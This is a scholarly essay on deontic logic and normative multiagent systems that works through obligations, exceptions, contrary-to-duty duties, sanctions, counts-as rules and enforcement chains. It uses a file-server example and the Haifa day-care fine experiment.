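The agent ranks {r₂, r₃} above {r₁, r₂}, and {r₁, r₂} above {r₁, r₃}. The input is o. Both r₁ and r₃ apply, and together they give m and ¬m, so no consistent set contains both. The rule r₂ does not apply, because p is not in the input, so adding it cannot make a set inconsistent. The maximal sets are therefore {r₁, r₂} and {r₂, r₃}. The set {r₁} is not maximal, because r₂ can be added. The agent prefers {r₂, r₃}, so the output is ¬m.

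With the opposite ranking, the output would be m. If the agent ranked neither set above the other, there would be two outputs, {m} and {¬m}. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever is in at least one output, and so accepts both m and ¬m. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what is in every output, which here is nothing.

This version of the theory also adds a condition to the priority relation. If two sets of motivations differ only in that one has goals where the other has desires, the agent must prefer the set with the goals. This rules out the lenient server, which put its desire to keep members above its goal of excluding violators.

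Finding the maximal sets can take a lot of computation. For the full logic, Steen reports that the constrained problem is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists believe to be harder than the problems in NP. Steen's program, *rio*, breaks the task into a series of satisfiability problems, checking in each whether some assignment of truth values makes a formula true. It produces a finite list from which all the obligations in a situation follow, so an agent does not have to guess possible duties and test them. Such tools are fairly new, and *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) says that proof systems for input/output logics are still at an early stage.

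### An exception for authorised backups

Suppose the server sometimes authorises a member to store a large backup. Let *auth* stand for "n has authorised a's backup". Boella and van der Torre define a permission as a goal of the normative agent not to count an act as a violation. So n permits a to exceed the limit, given authorisation, if it has the goal g₄ below:

- g₁: member → x
- g₂: member ∧ ∼x → V(∼x, a)
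- g₃: member ∧ V(∼x, a) → s
- g₄: member ∧ auth ∧ ∼x → ¬V(∼x, a)

Let a be a member with an authorised backup of 3 GB. The input is member, auth and ∼x. The goal g₁ gives x, which contradicts the input, so no consistent set contains g₁. The goals g₂ and g₄ contradict each other, so the maximal sets are {g₂, g₃} and {g₃, g₄}. If n gives g₄ priority over g₂, it selects {g₃, g₄}, and the output is ¬V(∼x, a). Since there is no violation, g₃ does not apply and n has no goal of excluding a. Without the authorisation, g₄ would not apply and n would aim to exclude a as before.

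In standard deontic logic, an act is permitted whenever it is not forbidden. Under the present definition, a permission requires its own goal, so a server with no rule about films has neither forbidden nor permitted them. If n ranked a permission below the prohibition, the permission would not protect a. An obligation can in turn override a permission. For example, n could have a goal, ranked above the permission, to treat even authorised backups as violations when the disk is nearly full.

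Boella and van der Torre illustrate the definition with a rule against entering fenced fields, which has an exception for fields near a river. They calculate the output for an agent that has entered such a field, and list "does not trespass" among the results. Their constraint should have removed this result, as it removed g₁ above, because the agent has trespassed. The verdict about the violation is correct either way. The slip is understandable, since one would like to say that n still wants the agent to stay out.

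Theories that rank possible worlds have more difficulty with exceptions, as Parent (2026) explains in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, in answer to an objection by the philosopher John Horty. These theories make x obligatory given Y when x is true in all the best Y-worlds. Suppose members ought to stay within 1 GB, but members who host the community's backups ought to exceed it. If agent a were a host in one of the best member-worlds, that world would also be one of the best host-worlds. Agent a would then have to be within the limit by the general duty and over it by the special one, which is impossible. So a is not a host in any of the best member-worlds, and the theory implies that members ought not to be hosts, although hosting was only meant to be an exception to the limit.

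Parent avoids this by ranking worlds twice, by how ideal and by how normal they are. The general duty concerns the most normal worlds, in which a is not a host. A host that stores 3 GB breaks no duty, because the more specific duty overrides the limit, so its world is as good as one where an ordinary member keeps to 1 GB. Boella and van der Torre's rules do not have the original problem, since no rule against being a host follows from these two duties under SI and CT.

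### Duties that arise from a breach

Suppose n measures everyone's files at noon, and members who are over the limit must delete the excess by evening. This is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which comes into force because the bearer has violated another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a fine for overdue library books. Let x now stand for "a is within the limit at noon" and d for "a deletes the excess by evening". The new obligation is O(d, s | member ∧ ∼x).

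It resembles an exception, since both apply in a special case of the general rule. But an authorised member has done nothing wrong, while a member that has to delete its excess has. Parent uses a test that separates them. A more specific obligation overrides a general one only if three things are true:

- The two obligations cannot both be fulfilled.
- The condition of the specific one implies the condition of the general one, but not the other way round.
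- The condition of the specific one is compatible with fulfilling the general one.

The duty of backup hosts to exceed 1 GB passes, because a member can be a host and still stay within the limit. The duty to delete the excess fails on the last point, because it applies only if a has exceeded the limit. Without that point, the duty to delete would cancel the limit, and a would have broken no rule by exceeding it.

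Standard deontic logic has no good way of writing such duties. The best-known illustration is a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. These four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let h stand for "he goes to help" and t for "he tells them". The first and last sentences are Oh and ¬h, and Pigozzi and van der Torre, using a variant about fast food, go through three ways of writing the two conditionals:

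| If he goes, he ought to tell them | If he does not go, he ought not to tell them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(h → t) | ¬h → O¬t | the sentences are inconsistent |
| O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | the second conditional follows from Oh |
| h → Ot | ¬h → O¬t | the first conditional follows from ¬h |

In the top row, Oh and O(h → t) give Ot by axiom K, while ¬h and ¬h → O¬t give O¬t. Axiom D does not allow both Ot and O¬t. The other two rows fail because a material implication is true whenever its condition is false. In the middle row, he goes in every ideal world, so any sentence beginning "if he does not go" is true in all of them. In the bottom row, he does not go, so any sentence beginning "if he goes" is true, whether it continues "he ought to tell them" or "he ought to burn down their house".

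Pigozzi and van der Torre distinguish two kinds of inference behind the puzzle. *Factual detachment* derives an unconditional duty from a conditional duty and the fact that its condition is true. For example, he is not going, so he ought not to tell them. *Deontic detachment* derives an unconditional duty from a conditional duty and a duty to make that condition true. For example, he ought to go, so he ought to tell them. Both are reasonable, but accepting both without restriction leads to contradictory duties.

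Input/output logic accepts both and then applies the constraint. The rules are ⊤ → h, h → t and ¬h → ¬t, and the input is ¬h. With out₁, the output includes h and ¬t. With out₃, CT also chains the first two rules to add t, so the output is inconsistent. As Steen shows, requiring consistency with the input removes only ⊤ → h. The rule h → t remains but no longer applies, and the output is ¬t. The man ought not to tell them he is coming, which is the answer most people would give. Chaining therefore works only while he can still fulfil the first duty in the chain.

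*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) proposes a simpler treatment using answer set programming, a form of logic programming. It treats an obligation only as a constraint that rules out certain outcomes, and a program should not draw further conclusions from it. This blocks the inference from "he ought to go" to "he ought to tell them". It also seems to block useful inferences, such as the one from n's goal of recognising a violation to n's goal of excluding a.

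An issuer deciding whether to punish faces much the same problem as Chisholm's man. Pigozzi and van der Torre restate the puzzle for two agents, where j should sanction i if i disobeys, and should not if i obeys. The server would face it too if it had the rule x → ¬V(∼x, a), which restrains it only when a has complied. After an overrun, CT would combine this rule with n's goal that x and produce ¬V(∼x, a), while g₂ produced V(∼x, a). The constraint prevents this clash by first discarding the goal that x, which a has already failed to meet.

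The drawback of the constraint is that once a is over the limit at noon, the output no longer includes the duty to stay within it. Parent discusses this as the "drowning effect" and points out that it makes compliance hard to check, because a check for violations assumes that the duty still holds. The file server can still keep track of the breach. Its goal of recognising a violation, g₂, has ∼x as part of its condition, so V(∼x, a) is in the output together with the new duty d. O(x, s | member) also remains true, because clause 1 uses only the context, member, as its input, and not the fact that a has exceeded the limit.

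A richer logic would not necessarily do better. Jones and Carmo, who wrote the standard definition of normative systems, proposed a series of logics for contrary-to-duty obligations between 1997 and 2022. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found an odd consequence of the latest one. Suppose a student's possible grades are A, B, C, D and F. If the grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and if it is C or D, it ought to be C. The argument then runs as follows:

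1. If the grade is A or B, it ought to be "A or C", since in that context "A or C" amounts to A.
2. If the grade is C or D, it ought to be "A or C", since in that context it amounts to C.
3. A duty that holds in two contexts holds in their union, so if the grade is A, B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
4. A duty still holds in a narrower context if one can still fulfil it, so if the grade is B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
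5. A is no longer possible, so the grade ought to be C.

The student who cannot get an A is therefore obliged to get a C, even though a B is available. Kjos-Hanssen checked the mathematics in Lean, a program for verifying proofs. The full 1997 system is even more limited, because its only non-trivial models contain a single forbidden world, and the only obligation in them is to avoid it.

The restrictions that make Boella and van der Torre's simplified logic look crude also block this argument. The logic's rules cannot have "A or C" on the right side, and step 3 is a form of OR, which out₃ lacks.

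### Contrary-to-duty obligations and sanctions

Theories that define obligation through sanctions have a particular difficulty with these duties. In Anderson's reduction, p is obligatory if its absence necessarily leads to V. The natural conditional version makes d obligatory given Y if □(Y ∧ ¬d → V). Now suppose that exceeding the limit necessarily leads to V:

□(member ∧ ∼x → V)

Strengthening the condition gives two further results:

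□(member ∧ ∼x ∧ ¬d → V)

□(member ∧ ∼x ∧ d → V)

So a member that has exceeded the limit ought to delete the excess, and also ought not to delete it. Every act becomes obligatory for that member, since V will hold whatever it does. The same problem arises in James Forrester's puzzle of the gentle murderer, where one should not kill, but should kill gently if one kills at all. Killing already leads to V, so killing gently and killing cruelly have the same status in the theory.

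*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) traces the problem to semantics that divide worlds only into ideal and non-ideal. A member that exceeds the limit and then deletes its files has improved the situation but not made it ideal. Expressing this requires at least three levels, and Anderson's V provides only two.

Kuijer (2012) proved a more general negative result in *Sanction Semantics and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*. The paper lists conditions that a logic should meet if it is to represent contrary-to-duty obligations by means of sanctions, and shows that no logic meeting all of them can represent these obligations faithfully. Sanctions can still be useful for this purpose, because dropping any one condition allows a logic that meets the rest and faithfully represents some contrary-to-duty obligations, though perhaps not all. The more recent proposals by Parent and by Rossi and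 Sprenger explain conditional obligation without sanctions, so they are not counterexamples to Kuijer's result.

Boella and van der Torre's definition avoids the problem with Anderson's V because it has a separate violation variable for each norm. If a member exceeds the limit, n recognises V(∼x, a), and if the member then fails to delete the excess, n also recognises V(∼d, a). The member therefore has one violation on its record if it deletes the excess files by evening and two if it does not. The definition probably also falls outside Kuijer's result, since it makes an obligation depend on what n and a want and not on whether a sanction follows in every possible case, although neither side has settled this.

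Even when two obligations have separate violations, an agent may have no separate motive to fulfil the second. Suppose n excludes members both for exceeding the limit and for failing to delete the excess. All six clauses hold for each obligation, so a ought to delete its excess files. But if a expects n to exclude it for the noon overrun anyway, it gains nothing by deleting them. For the evening rule to have any effect, the designer needs a lighter sanction for the overrun, such as blocking a's uploads for a day, and should reserve exclusion for members who leave the excess in place.

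## Recognising a violation and applying a sanction

The six clauses represent the breach (∼x), its recognition as a violation (V(∼x, a)) and the sanction (s) separately, because a breach can occur without being recognised as a violation, and a violation can be recognised without being sanctioned.

An agent that fails to recognise a breach has usually failed to observe it. In their model of virtual communities, Boella and van der Torre give each agent a list of the facts it can observe, and the agent assumes that everything else has stayed the same. If agent n's disk counter broke on Friday, when agent a was storing 0.8 GB, n will still believe on Monday that a is storing 0.8 GB, whatever a has uploaded since. *Enforceable Social Laws* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) treats the choice of a control system, including how to monitor agents that one cannot fully observe, as a separate problem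 from the choice of the laws.

It is also common for a violation to be recognised but not sanctioned. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that staff at private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, commonly wrote down the names of parents who collected their children late. The contract set no penalty for lateness, and a teacher waited with the child.

### Counts-as rules

A violation is a different kind of fact from an overrun. Anyone with access to the disk can measure 1.2 GB, but no measurement of the disk alone reveals a violation. In the philosopher John Searle's terms, the overrun is a brute fact and the violation is an institutional fact, as are marriages, money and property. Institutional facts depend on constitutive norms, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Constitutive norms make an activity possible, as the rules of chess do for chess, whereas table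 manners only regulate eating, which would exist without them.

Boella and van der Torre model constitutive norms as beliefs of the normative system n. For n, a fact p counts as an institutional fact q in context C exactly when n believes that p and C together have q as a consequence. These counts-as rules look like n's other belief rules but work differently. The belief that a dropped glass breaks is about the world and could be false, whereas if n believes that a fenced field is somebody's property, no further fact about the field makes this true, because the ownership exists only in n's beliefs.

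The file server needs rules about whose file is whose as soon as members can put files in each other's folders. Suppose n counts any file in a's folder as a's file. Another member could then push a over the limit by putting a film there. The server can prevent this by counting each file as its uploader's instead, without changing the 1 GB limit or the threat of exclusion. Boella and van der Torre defend such rules, called constitutive norms, on these grounds: a state can introduce a new banknote without rewriting every law that mentions money. They accept that constitutive norms make the set of rules larger, and that a designer has to weigh this against the benefit.

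The system could let people enter a fenced field near a river in two ways. It could permit entry to property near a river, or it could exclude such fields from what counts as property. The permission would only excuse people who enter, while the exclusion would also stop other norms about property, such as a tax, from applying to the field.

Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre (2009), in *Ruling the Blocks World*, point out that a designer who widens what counts as a violation does not need to create a new enforcement procedure. For example, if the community already has a procedure for dealing with violators, it only has to add that sharing a password counts as a violation.

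### Three levels of detail

In their paper on the delegation of power, Boella and van der Torre describe the step from violation to sanction at three levels of detail. Only clauses 2 and 4 of the definition, which cover recognising and sanctioning a violation, change between levels. For the most detailed level, suppose one member of the community acts as its judge and another as its police. Let j stand for "the judge records an overrun by a" and k for "the police close a's account".

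| Level | Clause 2: the violation | Clause 4: the sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | n believes Y ∧ ∼x → V(∼x, a) | n believes Y ∧ V(∼x, a) → s |
| n decides | n desires and aims at Y ∧ ∼x → V(∼x, a) | n desires and aims at Y ∧ V(∼x, a) → s |
| Other agents act | n aims at Y ∧ ∼x → j, and believes j → V(∼x, a) | n aims at Y ∧ V(∼x, a) → k, and believes k → s |

At the automatic level, the overrun counts as a violation, and the violation counts as the end of a's membership. Nobody decides anything, so n's desires for no violation and no exclusion have no decision to restrain. This is close to Anderson's reduction, with n's beliefs in place of necessity. It works for exclusion because membership is an institutional fact, which n can end by ceasing to believe in it. It would not work for a sanction such as seizing a's hard drive, because someone has to physically take the drive.

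The middle level is the definition with six clauses, where n may fail to notice an overrun or decide to overlook it.

At the most detailed level, n no longer acts. It has the goal that the judge record overruns, and the judge's record counts as a violation. Delegating power requires both of these rules. With the goal alone, the judge's records would have no legal effect. If there were only the counts-as rule, the judge could create violations, but n would not mind whether it ever did. The judge and the police also have their own desires. The restraints in clauses 3 and 5 belong to n, so a judge with a grudge against agent a has no reason to share them.

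Boella and van der Torre's example is a car that had a catalytic converter but still got a fine because it lacked the stamp certifying it. On the automatic description, the car met the rule, so there was no breach and therefore no violation. The fine makes sense only on the most detailed description, where a car counts as catalytic for legal purposes once somebody with the power to certify it has done so. It seems better to say that the authorities recognised a violation of the pollution rule without a breach of it than to say that the driver broke a legal requirement to have the stamp, because the stamp is only there as evidence about the exhaust.

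The same thing could happen to a if a faulty counter showed 1.1 GB when a stores 0.9 GB, and the judge recorded an overrun. V(∼x, a) would then be true even though x is also true. Correcting the counter would not remove the violation, because the violation follows from the judge's record, not from the files. The community therefore also needs an act that counts as cancelling a violation, such as a successful appeal. The automatic description needs no appeals, but it is accurate only where the judge and the police make no mistakes and never ignore a violation.

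### Who makes the enforcer enforce

If enforcement depends on agents' decisions, those agents need a motive to enforce. In law, rules of procedure address officials such as legislators, lawyers and policemen. *Substantive and procedural norms in normative multiagent systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2008) uses such norms to motivate software agents that play a role in the normative system.

In the file-sharing community that inspired the server example, a local provider, n, controls the disk, and a separate authority, c, controls membership. Suppose c wants every provider to limit its members to 1 GB. It could oblige n to issue such a rule, but n might publish the rule and never enforce it. Nor could c check whether n really had the goals that make up an obligation, because only n's behaviour is visible. Boella and van der Torre therefore define an obligation to oblige in terms of what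 n does about breaches. With a subscript for the agent that does the recognising, c obliges n to oblige a to do x when c obliges n to see to it that V<sub>n</sub>(∼x, a), in the context Y ∧ ∼x. If n overlooks an overrun, c can recognise a violation by n:

V<sub>c</sub>(∼V<sub>n</sub>(∼x, a), n)

The construction can be repeated for as many layers as the community has.

The informal account requires the provider, n, both to recognise the breach and to sanction it. The formal definition mentions only the recognition, so n could log every overrun, punish nobody, and still satisfy c. A designer would need a second obligation, from c to n, requiring n to exclude a after recognising the violation. The definition also tests n only when somebody exceeds the limit, so a provider that doesn't intend to enforce the rule does nothing wrong as long as its members comply.

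The authority can also oblige n *not* to recognise something as a violation. The member is then *entitled* to do it, whatever n's local policy, which is stronger than having n's permission. In one of Boella and van der Torre's examples, a wants to download a file that c's policy entitles it to, but n forbids the download. The provider n would like to enforce its ban, but it cares more that c does not consider it a violator, so it lets the download go ahead. If n believes that a is a hacker who will damage the system, however, it punishes a and accepts that c will consider it a violator, because it cares most about avoiding damage. The entitlement therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that a will get the file.

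In another example, the provider n forbids access to a resource but permits it in a special context, while c requires providers to treat every access as a violation. When a uses the resource in the special context, n follows c and punishes a for something n's own policy allowed. Here a wants the resource enough to accept the sanction, but a more cautious member that had read only the local policy would have good reason to complain. The model correctly predicts n's behaviour. It also shows that under two layers of rules, a permission from the local authority may give very little protection against sanctions.

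This moves the problem up a layer, since c must also be willing to enforce. If c is lazy, n has no reason to fear it, and a may then have no reason to fear n. In Boella and van der Torre's model, the chain ends at the highest authority, which nobody watches and which acts only on its own goals.

Grossi and colleagues describe the regress in general terms. To implement a set of norms, a designer sets aside those that agents cannot break and those with automatic penalties. The rest need enforcers, whose duties are new norms that need implementing in turn. The process ends only at a layer where every norm is of a kind that takes care of itself. Their own example of a working enforcer is a small game, in which the first number in each cell is the member's payoff and the second is the enforcer's:

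| | Enforcer neglects its duty | Enforcer does its duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Member violates** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Member complies** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players doing as they should is the only outcome from which neither would want to deviate alone. This depends entirely on the enforcer getting 1 for doing its duty and 0 for neglecting it, and the game does not include whoever must supply those payoffs.

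Grossi and colleagues also report another proposal by Boella and van der Torre, in which the enforcers control each other and do not cooperate. The chain then becomes a circle, so every authority is watched. The weak point is the requirement that enforcers do not cooperate, because two moderators could easily agree not to report each other.

Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, let the designer decide where enforcement stops, which means accepting that some violations will go unpunished. For violations that must have consequences, they make the system itself the enforcer, modelled as a special agent that cannot make its own decisions and only follows its specification. They also distinguish an obligation to sanction from an authorisation to sanction. An authorised moderator may exclude agent a but violates no obligation by not doing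 so, so nobody has to enforce a further duty on the moderator. They would reserve obligations to sanction for cases where the interaction cannot continue without the sanction.

### The day-care experiment

An automatic charge does not depend on an enforcer's willingness to act, but it may change how people see the rule. Gneezy and Rustichini tested the effect of a fine at ten day-care centres in Haifa between January and June 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four served as controls. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

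The fine was small. Parents paid 1,400 shekels a month for each child, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and illegal parking cost 75. Their weekly counts give these averages per centre:

| Weeks | Late pick-ups per week, centres with the fine | Late pick-ups per week, control centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, first weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, later weeks of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
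| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled under the fine and stayed at the new level after the fine ended. The control group had no significant trend.

One of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations is that the fine turned lateness into a purchase. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not abuse. Afterwards, they were buying extra childcare at a posted price and had no need to feel guilty. The notice called the charge a fine and complained that parents had been coming late, but the charge appeared on the monthly bill, and nobody had to tell a parent that they had done wrong. On this reading, there was less lateness when the centres had recognition without a sanction than when they had a sanction that parents no longer connected with a violation.

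Under the six-clause definition, a fine differs from a price in what the issuer wants. The managers presumably still wanted parents to come on time, but the parents may have treated the fine as a price. If so, it is not enough for n to want members to stay within 1 GB. Its response to an overrun must also make this clear, for example by sending the member a notice of the violation before charging it anything.

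Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not involve guilt or kindness. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could not know what would happen if they were late too often. Their model is a game with two types of owner, one that can expel a child and one that can only impose a fine smaller than the value of the extra time to parents. Parents do not know which type they face, so they limit their lateness. An owner who introduces the fine reveals that she is the mild type, and parents then come as late as they like. They have no reason to stop when the fine is removed, because they still know that nothing worse will happen.

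The figures fit this second explanation a little better. The first does not by itself explain why the lateness persisted in the last four weeks, after the price was removed. It needs the extra assumption that people keep treating a thing as a commodity once it has been one. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data cannot rule out either explanation. Separating the two would require a group of centres where the manager spoke to late parents without charging them, which the experiment did not include. Gneezy and Rustichini also say that a large enough fine would surely have worked.

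The difference between the explanations matters for artificial agents because a selfish program has no guilt for n's charge to remove. But it can learn from a small charge that n is unlikely to exclude anybody, and so store more.

### Sanctions in agent programming languages

Languages for programming agents have often tied sanctions closely to norms. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes N-2APL, in which the sanction is part of the norm, and NoA and the Normative Programming Language (NPL), which treat a sanction as another obligation. The paper extends NPL into NPL(s), in which norms and sanctions are separate parts of a program.

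A norm in NPL(s) creates an obligation when the norm's condition becomes true. The obligation specifies an agent, a goal, a deadline and a condition for staying in force, and it eventually becomes fulfilled, unfulfilled or inactive. For each of these outcomes, the norm can list sanction rules to consult. Each sanction rule has its own condition, and several norms can share the same rule.

In their example, Alice has three seconds to reach a certain goal. She misses the deadline, which triggers a sanction rule that applies unless she has an emergency. She has none, so the rule creates a fine of 20. A second norm then gives Bob two seconds to collect ten times the fine, or 200, from Alice. If Bob fails, another rule creates a sanction that removes him from the system.

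The example's few lines of code contain most of the structure described in the previous sections. If Alice had an emergency, her obligation would still count as unfulfilled, but she would not be fined. In the exception for authorised backups, n's permission meant that there was no violation at all. This difference would matter to anyone who later checked Alice's record. Bob is an enforcer with an enforcer of his own, and the chain ends with his removal, which Yan and colleagues assume the environment will carry out. The last step is therefore automatic, as Grossi and colleagues would predict.

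The NPL(s) interpreter only determines that a sanction is due. Something else has to act on that result, such as an agent, another norm, or a device like a camera that issues fines at red lights.

Yan and colleagues built the language into agents on JaCaMo, a multiagent programming platform. Each agent has a store of norms and sanction rules, called *De Jure*, and a record of past sanctions and their results, called *De Facto*. A Detector finds violations, an Evaluator chooses a sanction, and an Executor applies it. The language's engine does the detecting, while the Evaluator and Executor are plans that a programmer can write differently for each agent. In terms of the three levels, this makes recognition automatic and leaves the sanction to the agents.

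The design was tested on a model of a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yoghurt and other liquids. A valve agent estimates how fast liquid flows through a valve, a station agent runs the filling station, and a plant agent assigns orders to stations. If a valve agent with a poor record causes a bad filling, the station agent tells it to adjust its estimate. After three violations in a row, the station agent tells the valve to clean itself. After five, the plant agent can stop sending orders to the station or call for a human to repair it.

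Some of the sanctions in Yan and colleagues' case study hardly count as sanctions under Boella and van der Torre's definition, because clause 6 requires the bearer to dislike them. Nothing suggests that a valve agent dislikes cleaning its valve. Adjusting an estimate corrects the error directly and would help even if the agent had no desires. Leaving a station out of future orders is closer to exclusion. Yan and colleagues assume that Executors always carry out the chosen sanction, and they leave tests in the real plant to future work. The case study therefore shows that one can program norms and sanctions separately, but it does not yet show that this leads to fuller bottles.

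A rule about three violations in a row also needs a way to count them. V(∼x, a) is either true or false, so it cannot record that a has exceeded the limit twice. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, solve this by labelling each violation with the norm, the agent and the time. They also distinguish repairing a violation from being punished for it. In their example, a person who drops litter in a square violates a norm that carries no punishment. The violation activates a second norm, which requires the person to pick up the litter within a certain time, and only someone who breaks this second norm has to pay a fine. The second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, like the duty to delete excess files by evening.

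Fornara and Colombetti divide sanctions by who has to act. An *active* sanction is something the violator must do to make up for the violation, and a *passive* one is something that others may do to the violator. Their example is a Dutch auction, where the auctioneer must lower the price if nobody has accepted it for a certain time. If the auctioneer fails to do so, the auctioneer must pay a fine, and the system may announce the lower price itself and reduce the auctioneer's public reputation. Paying the fine in time extinguishes the violation, which otherwise becomes irrecoverable. The system's actions don't affect this status, because the auctioneer is not responsible for whether others use their powers. The original definition covers only passive sanctions, since its sanction is an act of n or a parameter.

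### Prevention

The alternative to recognising and sanctioning violations is to make them impossible, which the literature calls *regimentation*. A disk quota is a simple example. Grossi and colleagues compare regimentation with enforcement in a toy world where a robot arm stacks blocks and is forbidden to move a block that has others on top of it. Regimentation removes the forbidden move from the game, while perfect enforcement keeps the move but lowers its payoff so that a rational arm never chooses it. Under regimentation, there are no violations to recognise and no enforcers to monitor.

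The system can also use a method in between, allowing an action and then judging it by its result. The robot arm may slide a block out of the middle of a tower, provided that the rest of the tower stays intact. Databases do something similar when they accept an update provisionally and roll it back if it clashes with another. The file server could accept any upload and, at midnight, undo those that left a member over 1 GB. Members could then go over the limit for an afternoon while they reorganised their files, which a strict quota would prevent. But this works only for actions that the system can undo, and deleting a film at midnight does not remove the copies that other people have already made.

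A designer can also regiment the agents themselves. Yan and colleagues found that most of the architectures they reviewed did this in some form, for example by removing forbidden actions from the list an agent chooses from. This does not help in an open system, where other people write the agents' programs.

Boella and van der Torre stress that their system is not preventative, and the case of the hacker is the best argument for their choice. If the community had made it impossible for providers to refuse a member, the provider would have had to let the hacker in. Under a norm, it could refuse and answer for the refusal afterwards. The argument is weaker where a single breach does serious and permanent damage, since a sanction can then help only by deterring other agents.

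Enforcement also tends to rely on prevention. Excluding *a* from the community is a sanction only if *a* can no longer log in, and *n* ensures this by blocking *a*'s account rather than forbidding *a* to use it.

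## How the bearer decides whether to comply

If no quota blocks the upload, the member a has to decide whether storing a large backup is worth the risk of exclusion. That depends on how the server n will respond, so Boella and van der Torre have the bearer predict n's decision before making its own. They call this *recursive modelling*. The member's model includes n's decision and, if n answers to a higher authority, n's model of that authority.

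### The decision procedure

In their formal version, a goes through these steps:

1. It takes a candidate decision, which must settle every one of its decision variables.
2. It works out the consequences by applying its belief rules to the current state and the decision. Anything that no rule changes stays the same.
3. It works out which of these facts n will observe, and from them what n will believe.
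4. For each decision open to n, it works out which of n's goals and desires would go unmet. It assumes that n will choose a decision that does best by n's own priority relation.
5. It adds n's response to the expected outcome and lists its own unmet goals and desires.
6. It repeats this for every candidate and chooses one that no other candidate beats.

A goal or desire is unmet, as before, when its condition holds and the thing wanted does not.

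Belief rules can conflict in step 2. For example, agent a may believe that compressing its files will bring them under 1 GB, but that this won't work if the files are films. When the files are films, both rules apply and contradict each other. The agent therefore ranks its belief rules too, and here it would rank the one about films higher.

In step 3, a tracks both its own beliefs about the situation and the beliefs it attributes to n. If the server measures only a's main folder and a puts the backup in another, a knows that it is over the limit but expects n to believe that it is not. Step 4 then uses the false belief attributed to n, according to which there is no breach to respond to.

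### The file server without numbers

Suppose agent a has a large backup, desires both to store it and to remain a member, and has no relevant goals. The server enforces its rule because it observes how much a stores and ranks its own goals above its own desires.

| Decision of a | Best response of n | Unmet desires of a |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to 1 GB | does nothing | to store the backup |
| Stores 1.2 GB | recognises a violation and excludes a | to remain a member |

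Neither list of unmet desires contains the other, so the choice depends on a's priority relation. If membership ranks higher, a obeys. Boella and van der Torre's first example has this form. The bearer would rather not make the effort the norm requires, and complies only because it ranks avoiding the sanction higher.

The result changes if storing the backup is one of a's goals. The agent in this version of the theory compares unmet goals first and considers desires only to break a tie. Obeying would leave a goal unmet and disobeying only a desire, so a stores 1.2 GB however much it dislikes exclusion. Clause 6 of the definition requires only that the bearer desire not to suffer the sanction, but for this type of agent, a sanction that frustrates only a desire can never outweigh a goal. To deter a, exclusion would have to prevent it from achieving another goal, such as finishing a project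 that only members can work on.

Formally, one decision beats another if agent a prefers every outcome it expects from the first to every outcome it expects from the second. A decision is optimal if no other decision beats it. This test is little help when a's beliefs allow several outcomes. Suppose a cares more about a complete backup than about membership, but has conflicting beliefs about whether such a large upload will arrive intact. Disobeying is then better than obeying if the upload works and worse if it fails. Neither decision beats the other, so both are optimal.

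The definition also lets the bearer, in effect, count on whichever of n's best responses suits the bearer. If n's ranking does not settle whether to exclude an offender, both responses count as optimal for n. The combination in which a disobeys and n does nothing then beats the one in which a obeys, and no combination beats the first. A designer who wants the threat to work against such a bearer has to make sure that n's ranking settles whether to exclude an offender.

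### Agent types

Two members with the same desires and information may choose differently because they settle conflicts in different ways. Boella and van der Torre take their account of these differences from *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001). BOID stands for the agent's four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Intentions result from earlier decisions, so they correspond roughly to goals here.

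An agent's type is the order in which these components overrule one another. There are 24 possible orders, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six in which beliefs come first, since an agent whose desires overruled its beliefs would be engaging in wishful thinking. To see the effect of the order, suppose a has time for one upload tonight. It had planned to upload its backup but would now rather upload some films, and either upload would take it over the limit.

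| What comes after beliefs | What a does tonight |
|---|---|
| Obligations | uploads nothing |
| Intentions | uploads the backup |
| Desires | uploads the films |

On nights when agent a has no plans but would like to upload the films, its compliance depends on the order of obligations and desires. If the order is beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires, it will stay within the limit. If desires come before obligations, it will not. Broersen and colleagues call agents *social* if obligations overrule desires and *selfish* if desires overrule obligations. They call agents whose intentions overrule both *stable* or *simple-minded*.

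The architecture applies all the belief rules it can, then one rule from the next component, and then returns to beliefs, so that the agent sees the consequences of each step before taking another. This is not always enough. In an example that Broersen and colleagues borrow, Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris and cannot do both. He must also tell Bob if he is not going to do Bob's task. Failing to tell Bob would badly damage Al's reputation, even though the task itself may be trivial. Al would overlook this if he compared only the two promises, so the full architecture works out complete outcomes before it selects one. Likewise, when a decides at noon whether to exceed the limit, it should consider the duty to delete the excess by evening.

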